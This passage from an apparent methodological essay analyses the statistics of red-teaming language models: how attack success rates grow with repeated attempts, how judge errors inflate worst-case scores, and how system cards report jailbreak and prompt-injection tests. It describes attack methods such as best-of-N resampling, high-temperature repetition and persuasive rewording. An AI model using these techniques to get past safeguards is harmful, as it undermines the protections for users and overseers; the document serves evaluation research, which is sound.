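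The observed maximum is expected to fall further short of the true maximum when the worst results are scarce. If the peaked distribution from Qiu and Zhang's simulations is rescaled to run from 0 to 10, their formula gives an expected maximum of about 9.1 after 100 trials. Reducing the shortfall to a tenth of its size would take ten times as many trials with a uniform distribution and about 316 times as many with the peaked one.

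A smooth curve may still be too optimistic a model of red teaming, where the worst behavior can be far more severe than the rest. Suppose that a model gives a response of severity 10 once in 1,000 trials on average and otherwise never goes above 3. If the trials are independent, the chance that 100 trials all miss the severe response is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. About nine in ten campaigns of that size would therefore report a maximum of 3 or less, with no sign in their scores that a 10 was possible.

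If the judge scored the trial correctly, the worst the model can do is at least as bad as the reported maximum. It could be worse, because some of the harmful requests that failed in Nguyen and colleagues' baseline run succeeded when the researchers repeated them.

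## Why the worst result rises with the number of trials

A red team that runs more trials will usually report a worse result, even if the model and the attacks stay the same. This effect does not depend on errors, so we can assume for now that the judge is always right and every recorded success is real.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each trial at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the other trials. One trial fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* trials all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In every other case at least one succeeds, which gives

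$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ trials}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Success probability per trial | 10 trials | 100 trials | 392 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attack with a 1% chance of success on each trial has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 trials and about a 98% chance in 392. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of 90 trials, where the chance of at least one success is about 60% although the attack is no better on any single trial.

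When *kp* is small, the chance of at least one success is close to *kp*, so doubling the trials almost doubles it. The approximation fails as *kp* approaches 1, because *kp* is the average *number* of successes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. The model would produce one harmful response a day on average. A footnote in the paper also puts the chance of at least one in a day at about 1, but the formula gives 63%, because some days would have several harmful responses and others none.

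The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If a system always gave the same response to the same prompt, repeating the prompt would never raise the score. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. For example, if the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each trial, ten trials have a 43% chance of at least one success, compared with 9.6% if it stays at 1%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, notes that near-duplicate prompts, independently varied prompts and adaptive attacks produce different curves. It advises red teams to choose the numbers of attempts before the test and report the results as a sequence, because a team that chooses afterwards can pick the number of attempts that makes the result look best.

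A few repeats will usually miss rare failures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging each prompt by one response misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and recommended at least three responses per prompt. Three responses may be enough to show how a model usually behaves, but they have only a 3% chance of revealing a failure that occurs 1% of the time.

### Why scores with different numbers of trials aren't comparable

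Some goals are easier to achieve than others. If a trial at goal *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, the expected ASR@k over *n* goals is the average of the formula over those goals:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR@}k] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

ASR@1, ASR@10 and ASR@392 therefore have different estimands.

The comparison of 89% with 31% that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined had this problem. Generation Exploitation, which scored higher, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies decoding settings such as temperature. Its developers drew eight responses at each of 49 settings to get the 392 per request. Greedy Coordinate Gradient spends 500 steps searching for text to add to the request, and its single response came from the final version. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival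 under another. As a fairer test, they suggest counting Greedy Coordinate Gradient as successful if any of 392 versions from its search worked.

They also ran an experiment to find out how much the decoding settings themselves mattered. They put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 responses to each request at each setting. For the larger model, the one-shot ASR was about 20% at nearly all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49, however, rose with temperature. (For the smaller model, the one-shot ASR rose more clearly as well.)

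This happened because a higher temperature spread the successes over more requests. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. A small chance adds little to the one-shot ASR but a lot to ASR@49. Three hypothetical models show how much the spread matters.

| Model | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | ASR@10 | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: always fails on 20% of goals, never on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
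| Y: fails 5% of the time on every goal | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| Z: fails 20% of the time on every goal | 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99.9% |

Models X and Z have the same one-shot ASR, but with ten trials attackers achieve 20% of the goals against X and 89% against Z. The average success rate is therefore not enough to calculate ASR@k with the formula. In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in 2.64% of trials. If every scenario had shared that probability, at least one of ten attempts would have been expected to succeed in 23% of the scenarios. The actual figure was 9.1%, because the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios.

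Repeating a plain request can work about as well as a purpose-built jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods and gave each one, unmodified, to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The earlier study reported 31% for single responses to the unmodified requests. Its best jailbreak reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Many of the requests were also fairly innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, which probably raised all of these figures. The experiment still supports the recommendation that developers of a new jailbreak should show that it beats asking the plain request the same number of times.

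The number of trials can also change which model looks more vulnerable. After one trial X looks four times as vulnerable as Y, but by the fifth trial Y looks worse. The ranking of real attacks can reverse in the same way. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. One attack randomly alters letters and capitalization, and the other uses a model trained to write text that defeats safeguards. The random alterations had a lower success rate after one attempt (ASR@1) but had overtaken the trained model by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model.

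Nguyen and colleagues found a bigger reversal, though its cause is less clear. Against Vicuna, setting the request inside a science-fiction story scored 32% with one response per goal, while repeatedly rewriting the request scored 64% with up to 25. When the researchers allowed each method five candidate responses, the story method scored 66% and rewriting scored 16%. To meet the new limit, they had cut rewriting from five separate searches to one. This also gave it fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. Rewriting also needs extra calls to a model to revise the request and check for refusals, so the two methods took unequal effort even with the same number of responses.

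### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues carried repetition much further. They put 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five openly available models, without any jailbreak, and generated 10,000 responses to each request at a temperature of 1.0. A judge program scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. For comparison, they also generated one response per request by always taking the most probable token. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful response. (The number before "B" in a model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters.)

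| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful response rose from about 5 to about 232. The table doesn't show how often the model gave harmful responses, since even a request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful response on each try has a 63% chance of being counted in the second column. The single response in the first column was also generated without random sampling, unlike those in the second. This difference doesn't explain the whole increase, because the share of requests with a harmful response kept rising for every model as the researchers drew more responses at the same temperature.

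The ranking of the models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 responses per request. A small test would therefore have favored Llama, even though Qwen was the safer choice against a persistent attacker. These are small models, well behind the strongest of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. However, rankings can cross for any models whose failures are spread differently over the requests.

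All 10,000 responses came from one wording of each request, and the wording mattered a good deal. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. They estimated the probability of a harmful response to each paraphrase using a sampling method designed for rare events. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful responses was less than one in a million for the original wording and 19% for one of the paraphrases. Repeating the original 10,000 times would probably have produced no harmful responses. A count of trials is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the number of different prompts used.

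### Severity scores and ranges

The highest severity score grows for the same reason. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that one trial has a severity of *x* or less. The maximum of *k* independent trials is at most *x* only if all of them are, so

$$P(\text{maximum} \le x) = F(x)^k$$

With yes-or-no verdicts this is the earlier formula again, because *F*(0) is 1 − *p*.

A hypothetical model gives responses with a severity of 0 in 90% of trials, 3 in 9%, 7 in 0.9% and 10 in 0.1%. The table gives the average result over many campaigns of each size.

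| Trials | Mean | Maximum | Range | Midrange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 4.4 |

The expected mean does not depend on the number of trials. With ten or more trials, nearly every sample includes a refusal, which scores zero, so the midrange is usually half the maximum and rises with it. For a symmetric distribution, the expected minimum falls as fast as the expected maximum rises, so the expected midrange stays the same.

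A red team that runs more trials is more likely to find the most severe response, whatever the distribution of severity. Suppose two teams run the same attacks on the same model, one with 100 trials and the other with 1,000, and no two responses are equally severe. Each of the 1,100 responses is equally likely to be the most severe, so the chance that the team with more trials found it is 1,000/1,100, or 91%. If the teams had instead tested two equally safe models, the model with more trials would look more dangerous 91% of the time when judged by its worst result.

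Medical researchers face a related problem when they combine clinical studies. They need each study's standard deviation, but some studies report only the smallest and largest measurements. An old rule of thumb divided the range by 4, and a later version divided it by 6 for samples above 70. In a 2014 paper, *Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation from the sample size*, Wan and colleagues pointed out that no fixed divisor can be right for every sample size. The range of normal data grows without limit as the sample grows, so dividing it by a fixed number gives an estimate that also grows without limit, even though the true standard deviation is finite.

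The expected range is 2σ times the expected maximum of *n* standard normal values, where σ is the standard deviation. *From Five-Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a review of such methods, gives Wan and colleagues' approximation, which rearranges to

$$\text{expected range} \approx 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n-0.375}{n+0.25}\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(*q*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *q*. The expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations for 10 observations, 5.0 for 100 and 6.5 for 1,000. The range of a sample of 100 can therefore be more than 50% larger than the range of a sample of 10 from the same population, so ranges can't be compared without knowing their sample sizes.

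This formula is unsuitable for correcting red-team scores. Severity scores are bounded, full of ties and usually concentrated near zero, so their range can stay small for hundreds of trials and then jump. The range also stops growing once it covers the whole scale. In the hypothetical model above, the expected range more than doubles between 10 and 100 trials, while it grows by about 60% for normal data.

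### The worst prompt looks worse than it is

If an attacker really has *k* tries, the higher ASR@k is the right figure, and its rise with *k* is not a bias. A red team introduces bias when it tests many prompts, picks the one with the highest observed success rate and reports that rate as the prompt's true success rate.

Suppose a team tests 100 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 10%. For any one prompt, the chance of four or more successes in ten trials is

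$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{3}\binom{10}{j}(0.1)^j(0.9)^{10-j} \approx 0.0128$$

The chance that at least one of the 100 prompts does this well is 1 − (1 − 0.0128)¹⁰⁰, or about 72%. On average, the highest observed rate is 39%, almost four times the true rate. About 35 prompts will have no successes. A reader of the results would probably conclude that the team had found some dangerous prompts and some harmless ones, even though all 100 were equally effective.

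More trials per prompt reduce the exaggeration, and more prompts increase it. With 100 trials for each of the 100 prompts, the highest observed rate averages about 18%. With ten trials per prompt, reducing the number of prompts from 100 to ten lowers the chance that at least one has an observed rate of 40% or more from 72% to 12%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured it on public rankings of AI models, where the selected result is the best score instead of the worst. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. The researchers estimated that luck had added 0.9 percentage points to that score. That is slightly more than the median rise in the benchmark's top score in 2025, which was 0.8 points across 13 rises. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated effect of luck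 on the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

The exaggeration is much larger in the red-team example, mainly because each prompt has only ten trials, whereas each model on SWE-bench Verified attempted 500 tasks. Xu and colleagues show that for closely matched models the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the bias takes four times as many tasks. Scores near the bottom of a ranking tend to be too low for the same reason, as with the 35 prompts that appeared harmless.

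The remedy is to choose the prompt with one set of trials and measure it with another. Xu and colleagues checked their own correction this way, choosing the top model on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. Across the benchmarks, the winning score was off by an average of 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 points with it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the same advice to social scientists who try several prompts and keep the best. It explains that the bias comes from selecting and evaluating on the same data. The bias arises even if the model learns nothing from the test.

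Red-team reports don't always make this separation. In their list of estimands, Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success rate of the best jailbreak template on new requests from its rate on the requests used to develop it. Their example of the second is GPTFuzzer, a program that generates jailbreak templates. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found in *The Great Pretender* that prompts accepted after a single success did worse when they had to succeed repeatedly, but attributed the drop to randomness in the judge.

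In the example, a team that found a prompt with four successes in ten could run it another 100 times. The expected result would be 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The team should leave the original ten trials out of the new estimate, because it selected the prompt for its unusually high result in those trials. Including them would give an average of 14 successes in 110 trials, or 12.7%, which is too high.

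Real prompts differ in effectiveness, so the prompt with the highest measured rate of harm may be both lucky and unusually effective. New trials can separate the two. Angell and colleagues took the paraphrases with the highest estimated probabilities of harm and drew new responses to them directly from the models. Harmful responses appeared after fewer samples than with the original wordings, so luck alone does not explain the differences between those paraphrases and the originals.

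## How judge errors and faulty runs enter a worst-case score

The calculations in the last section assumed a perfect judge. Real judges make mistakes, and a score based on the worst of many trials picks up the mistakes that make a model look dangerous.

Suppose a trial achieves its goal with probability *p*. The judge's true-positive rate, *t*, is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of all other responses that it wrongly counts as successes. A judged success is either a real one that the judge recognised, with probability *tp*, or a response that it misread, with probability *f*(1 − *p*). Adding the two gives the chance that a trial ends in a judged success:

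$$q = tp + f(1-p)$$

If the trials are independent, the chance that a red team reports at least one success in *k* trials is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

When the model never misbehaves, *p* is 0 and *q* equals *f*, so the score depends only on the judge. A judge that wrongly marks one harmless response in 1,000 as a success has a 1% chance of producing at least one false success in ten trials, 9.5% in 100 and 63% in 1,000. A model that really fails once in 1,000 trials would give the same figures with a perfect judge, so an "any success" score can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a 1% false-positive rate and 50 trials per goal produce a reported ASR of about 39.5% with no real successes.

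The table shows results for a model that sometimes misbehaves. The judge correctly labels 90% of real successes and mislabels 0.1% of other responses as successes, with 1,000 trials per goal. Judge precision, *tp*/*q*, is the share of judged successes that are real.

| Real success rate per trial | Chance of at least one real success | Chance of at least one judged success | Judge precision |
|---|---|---|---|
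| 0 | 0 | 63% | 0 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 66% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 85% | 47% |
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but its precision falls from 90% to 8% as real successes become rarer. Judge errors therefore distort the scores of the safest models most, which are also the models where finding any failure takes the largest campaigns.

Missed successes matter much less than false positives. If the judge in the table made no false positives, missing 10% of real successes would have almost the same effect as running 10% fewer trials. At a real success rate of 0.1%, the reported figure would be 59% instead of 63%.

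A long campaign needs an extremely accurate judge. The chance of at least one false success in *k* trials stays below 5% only if *f* is below roughly 0.05/*k*, which is one in 20,000 for 1,000 trials. Ordinary validation can't establish a rate that low. If a team checks a judge on 1,000 harmless responses and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that *f* is below about 0.3%. A judge with that error rate would still report at least one success in 95% of 1,000-trial campaigns against a harmless model.

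### Judges that treat models differently

Judge errors often change how models rank because they don't affect every model's score equally, as Chouldechova and colleagues show. In their example, two systems each give a harmful response half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the reported ASRs are 46% and 60%. The judge would produce these figures if it flagged 76% of harmful responses (*t*) and 16% of harmless ones (*f*) from the first system, and 90% and 30% from the second. Its overall accuracy is the same for both because it misses more harmful responses from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless ones from the second.

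That example uses one trial per goal, but repeated trials can turn a negligible difference in error rates into a large difference in scores. Suppose a judge misreads 0.01% of one harmless model's responses as harmful, and 0.1% of another's. The models' one-shot scores differ by 0.09 percentage points, but with 1,000 trials per goal, their scores are 9.5% and 63%.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite published tests in which two judges often misclassified the distinctive safe responses of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as compliance, though they seldom made this error with other models. In another comparison they cite, a rule-based judge gave the same jailbreak an attack success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT-based judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

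Faulty runs can enter the score in the same way. An empty reply contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching would count it as a success unless someone had filtered it out. If a server fault returned an empty reply once in 1,000 calls, that alone would produce the 0.1% false-positive rate in the table. Generation Exploitation had a related problem when its classifier counted responses made up entirely of special tokens, such as the end-of-text marker. It removed those responses before calculating the score.

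### What people found in the flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, and ran five attacks against four open-weight models. One attack, best-of-N, sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request and kept the response that a judge scored as most harmful.

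Labelling all of the output would have taken too long, so the researchers screened it with a classifier trained for the StrongREJECT benchmark. People labelled only the responses that the classifier scored above 0.5. The scale ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a response labelled 3 or more counted as harmful. Labellers did not have to decide whether harmful instructions would work. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and obtained another 4,272 labels through an outside service. When they reviewed 90 of the outside assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

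Of the 6,642 flagged responses, people considered 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The classifier's precision on this sample was therefore 22%. (The paper attaches 78% to the harmful group, but that doesn't match its counts. It also says that labels became less common from 1 to 5, which suggests that the counts are right and the percentages are swapped.)

The researchers also tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) on 2,746 of the labelled responses. Half of these were harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average the judges did only slightly better. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

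"Coin flip" describes how the judges did on difficult cases. The screening had removed the plain refusals, which are usually easy to recognise, and any harmful responses that the StrongREJECT classifier had missed. A judge could do badly on the rest and still be right about the great majority of all responses.

For the same reason, the audit measures precision and not the false-positive rate, *f*. Even with a judge that recognises every real success, a precision of 22% implies an *f* of about 0.36% if 0.1% of trials really succeed, but 39% if 10% do. Calculating *f* would require knowing how many harmless responses the classifier correctly left unflagged.

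Low precision can still change a ranking. In one of the audit's comparisons, best-of-N had the highest ASR of any attack before correction and the lowest after it. This fits the formula, since each of an attack's thousands of attempts can produce a false positive.

Some attacks, such as GCG-REINFORCE, also use a judge's verdicts to guide their search. The false-positive rate may then rise during the attack, because a prompt that fools the judge counts as progress. The audit's evidence for this is weak. Human ratings of harmfulness stayed largely flat as the attacks proceeded, but the judges' scores didn't rise consistently.

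### When a goal has several judged successes

The audit's correction multiplies the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This is right if each achieved goal depends on one flagged response, but too harsh if many goals have several. Suppose that a goal has *m* judged successes, each of which is real with probability π, independently of the others. All of them are false with probability (1 − π)ᵐ, so

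$$P(\text{at least one is real}) = 1-(1-\pi)^m$$

| Judge precision | 1 judged success | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 54% | 79% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 22% | 22% | 39% | 71% | 92% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |

*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) relied on this effect to answer the objection that repeated sampling only exploits a weak judge. The researchers tested five attacks on four small open-weight models, again using HarmBench requests and a StrongREJECT judge. Two people graded 400 responses that the judge had flagged. The judge's precision was 59% when the model gave a single response by always taking the most probable token, and 54% for responses that were the only one flagged in a run with repeated sampling. The researchers chose the second group because a goal with only one judged success is the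 most exposed to a false positive.

Sampling more responses still raised the ASR a great deal after correction. The correction lowered the ASR of Greedy Coordinate Gradient against Gemma 3 1B from 25% to 20% with one response, and from 73% to 70% with 50 responses. The 50-response score fell proportionally less because most successful runs contained several harmful responses.

The published one-response figures don't quite match the stated method. Multiplying 25% by a precision of 59% gives 15%, while the paper's 20% would require a precision of about 80%. This discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. Even if every goal achieved with 50 responses had depended on a single flagged response, a precision of 54% would have reduced the 73% to 39%, still well above both 15% and 20%. If the one-response scores are multiplied by the stated 59%, the same harsh correction leaves 50 responses ahead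 of one for every attack and model in the study.

The precision in this study was more than twice the 22% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, although both used StrongREJECT judges. The labelling rules differed, and the audit included best-of-N runs with up to 10,000 attempts. Precision depends on how often the attacks really succeed, so a team can't safely reuse a figure from a study with different attacks or a different number of trials.

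The formula overstates the chance of a real success when the judge's errors are correlated. Suppose that at 30% of the goals with judged successes, the model habitually gives a harmless response that the judge always mistakes for a success. At the other goals, 77% of judged successes are real, so the average precision is 54%. With five judged successes at a goal, the formula gives a 98% chance that at least one is real. The true figure is 70%, and collecting more judged successes can't raise it. The translation attacks in Nguyen and colleagues' study could cause such errors, because a model that translates a request instead of answering it may do so in several languages, and keyword matching will count every translation as a success.

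An average precision also may not apply to the goal in question. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 10,000 trials, a goal that the model never achieves will have about ten judged successes. Putting *m* = 10 and a precision of 54% into the formula would then imply that at least one success was almost certainly real, even though none were. Several judged successes are better evidence in a short run. Even if *f* were 1%, the chance of three or more false positives in 50 independent trials would be only 1.4%. Beyer and colleagues' argument is therefore fairly convincing for 50 responses, but it doesn't extend to arbitrarily long campaigns.

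A panel of judges won't necessarily help, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In the Coin Flip audit, some requests produced near-unanimous verdicts that were consistently wrong. One judge was right 59% of the time overall but only 30% when all the others were wrong. If its errors had been independent of theirs, its accuracy would have been about the same in both cases.

### The same attacks under different judges

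Judges can differ widely on a worst-case score. When Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 responses to each of the 50 requests, the reported ASR was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT-style judge. An informal estimate from reading the responses, based on one researcher's view of what counted as a success, was about 42%. It largely agreed with the StrongREJECT-style judge on the requests that judge had counted as successes.

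On that estimate, roughly 29 of the 50 successes under keyword matching were false. Yet keyword matching had found no successes in the baseline run, when each request got one response. One error-prone judge could easily produce both results. If every response had a 4.2% chance of passing the keyword test, there would be a 12% chance of no successes in 50 single responses, and an even chance that all 50 requests would have at least one success after 100 responses each. Finding no successes in a short test is therefore poor evidence that the judge will be reliable in a long one.

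The study's main benchmark, which covered eight attacks and three models, shows that the judges did not simply differ in strictness.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

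Translation was the most successful attack under keyword matching and the classifier, and the least successful under the StrongREJECT-style judge. The story attack never succeeded according to the classifier but often did according to the StrongREJECT-style judge. The classifier and the StrongREJECT-style judge therefore differ in more than strictness, since the stricter judge would have given both attacks lower scores.

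Disagreement between the judges doesn't establish which one is wrong, and some of it comes from their different definitions of success. The StrongREJECT-style judge may also have been biased. It ran on Qwen3-30B, the same model that had written the persuasive prompts, and persuasion came first under that judge. Determining which judge is wrong would require independent human labels for individual responses, including ones the judges hadn't flagged.

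### A limit on the false-positive rate

A long experiment can itself put a limit on *f*, because frequent false positives would have produced successes almost everywhere. The useful case is the lowest score in Angell and colleagues' test of 10,000 responses per request. Olmo-3-7B had at least one judged success for 17.9% of the 313 requests, or 56 of them. Suppose, as pessimistically as possible, that all 56 were false. If every response had the same independent chance *f* of a false positive, then

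$$1-(1-f)^{10{,}000} = 0.179 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 0.00002$$

Any real successes among the 56 would make *f* smaller, so a uniform false-positive rate was at most about two in 100,000. Allowing for chance variation with 313 requests raises the limit only to about 2.6 in 100,000. Under the same assumptions, the 0.1% rate from the start of this section would have produced a judged success for practically every request.

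If the limit also held for Llama-3.1-8B, false positives alone would have flagged about 17.9% of its requests, far below the 74.0% reported. Most of that model's score would then have to come from real successes. But the judge may misjudge one model's responses more often than another's, as it did with Claude 2.1, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is fallible.

The assumption that *f* is the same for every request is even more doubtful. Suppose the judge misread 1% of harmless responses to a tenth of the requests and never made a mistake on the others. After 10,000 responses, nearly all of that tenth would have a false success, or about 10% of all requests, which is still below 17.9%. Yet the average false-positive rate would be 0.1%, or 50 times the limit. The calculation therefore rules out a high error rate only if the errors are spread evenly over the requests.

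A judge that mistakes only two in 100,000 harmless responses for successes can still be wrong about most of the successes it reports. If real successes occurred only 0.56 times in 100,000 trials and the judge recognised all of them, its precision would be 22%, the same as in the Coin Flip audit.

### Errors shared by every run

A misread response affects one trial, or at most the trials that resemble it, but an error in the test setup can affect every run, and no choice of summary will remove it. If a fault adds the same amount *b* to every severity score, the mean, the median, the midrange and the maximum all rise by *b*. The median's breakdown point of about one half does not help, because the fault has changed every observation. The range stays the same, so the fault cannot be detected from the spread of the scores.

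A shared fault can also hide danger. A broken tool that prevents every attack from working corrupts all *n* scores at once, so the red team would report a maximum of 0 however vulnerable the model was. The maximum is exposed to this fault even though lowering it without limit takes *n* replacements.

A recent test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, had a fault that probably worked in the attackers' favour. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, built without any deliberate way in. The institute switched off the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's models and tested whether they could find and exploit a route through the network on their own.

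GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's article *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The simulation had no security team to respond to the attack, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than the institute had intended.

If each success is coded as 1, the mean, median, midrange, minimum and maximum all equal 1, and dropping the most extreme runs would not change them. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate is at least 78%, but only on the network as the institute actually set it up. More runs with the same setup error would make that estimate more precise without showing how often the model would succeed from the intended starting point.

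EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. Leaving that run out gives a success rate of 100%, and counting it as a failure gives 92%, but an "any success" score is 1 either way. Leaving the run out seems fairer, provided the problem had nothing to do with what the model was doing.

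An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every run. If it had the same extra access, then the access alone was not enough to break into the network, and the difference between the models' results reflects a real difference in ability. That still wouldn't show whether the newer models needed the access. To find out, the institute would have to correct the error and run them again. Even a few corrected runs would be more informative than hundreds with the error.

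## How published evaluation reports summarise repeated attacks

AI developers publish many of their red-team results in the system cards they release alongside new models. Most headline figures in recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI are either averages over trials or versions of ASR@k, and the cards give both for some tests. They seldom rely on a single worst result.

The first six rows of the table come from Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The other four come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, ran the benchmark named after it and supplied Shade, an automated attacker.

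| Test and model | Headline result | How it combines trials | Goals and trials | Judge | Successes or interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser injections, Fable 5.1 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | Average and ASR@10 | 110 × 10 | Program | 29 successes |
| Shade, coding, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | Average and ASR@200 | 40 × 200 | Not stated | No interval |
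| Shade, computer use, Fable 5.1 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | Average and ASR@200 | 14 × 200 | Not stated | 2 successes |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% at 1, 10 and 15 attempts | ASR@k | 37 scenarios, 7,124 runs | Not stated | 5 successes |
| Malicious coding requests, Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% refused | Average | 61 × 10 | Not stated | No interval |
| Influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 | Median | 2 × 8 | Scoring rubric | No interval |
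| Fixed jailbreak prompts, GPT-6 Astra | Refusal rate | Average | Not stated | Not stated | 95% intervals |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra | "Worst-case defender success rate" | ASR@k, reversed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Indirect prompt injections, GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% resisted | Average | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% at 15 attempts | ASR@k | 1,810 attacks, scenarios not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

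The "worst-case" rate in OpenAI's card takes the worst result for each goal, then averages over goals. The model passes a goal only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts, so the rate equals 100% minus ASR@*n*. A single unsafe response can make the model fail one goal, but it can't reduce the whole score to zero when there are other goals the model passes.

Anthropic's influence-campaign test is the only one in the table that reports a median. It measures how well a version of the model with less safety training can run a deceptive campaign on simulated social media. A few wrong scores have little effect on the median, but it is an odd choice if the concern is an attacker who runs several campaigns and needs only one to work. The choice matters little for Mythos 5.1, because its medians were only 2.5 and 3.5 points below the maximum of 32, so its best runs could not have scored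 much higher.

### Claude Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the attack success rate rose with the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that, when the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

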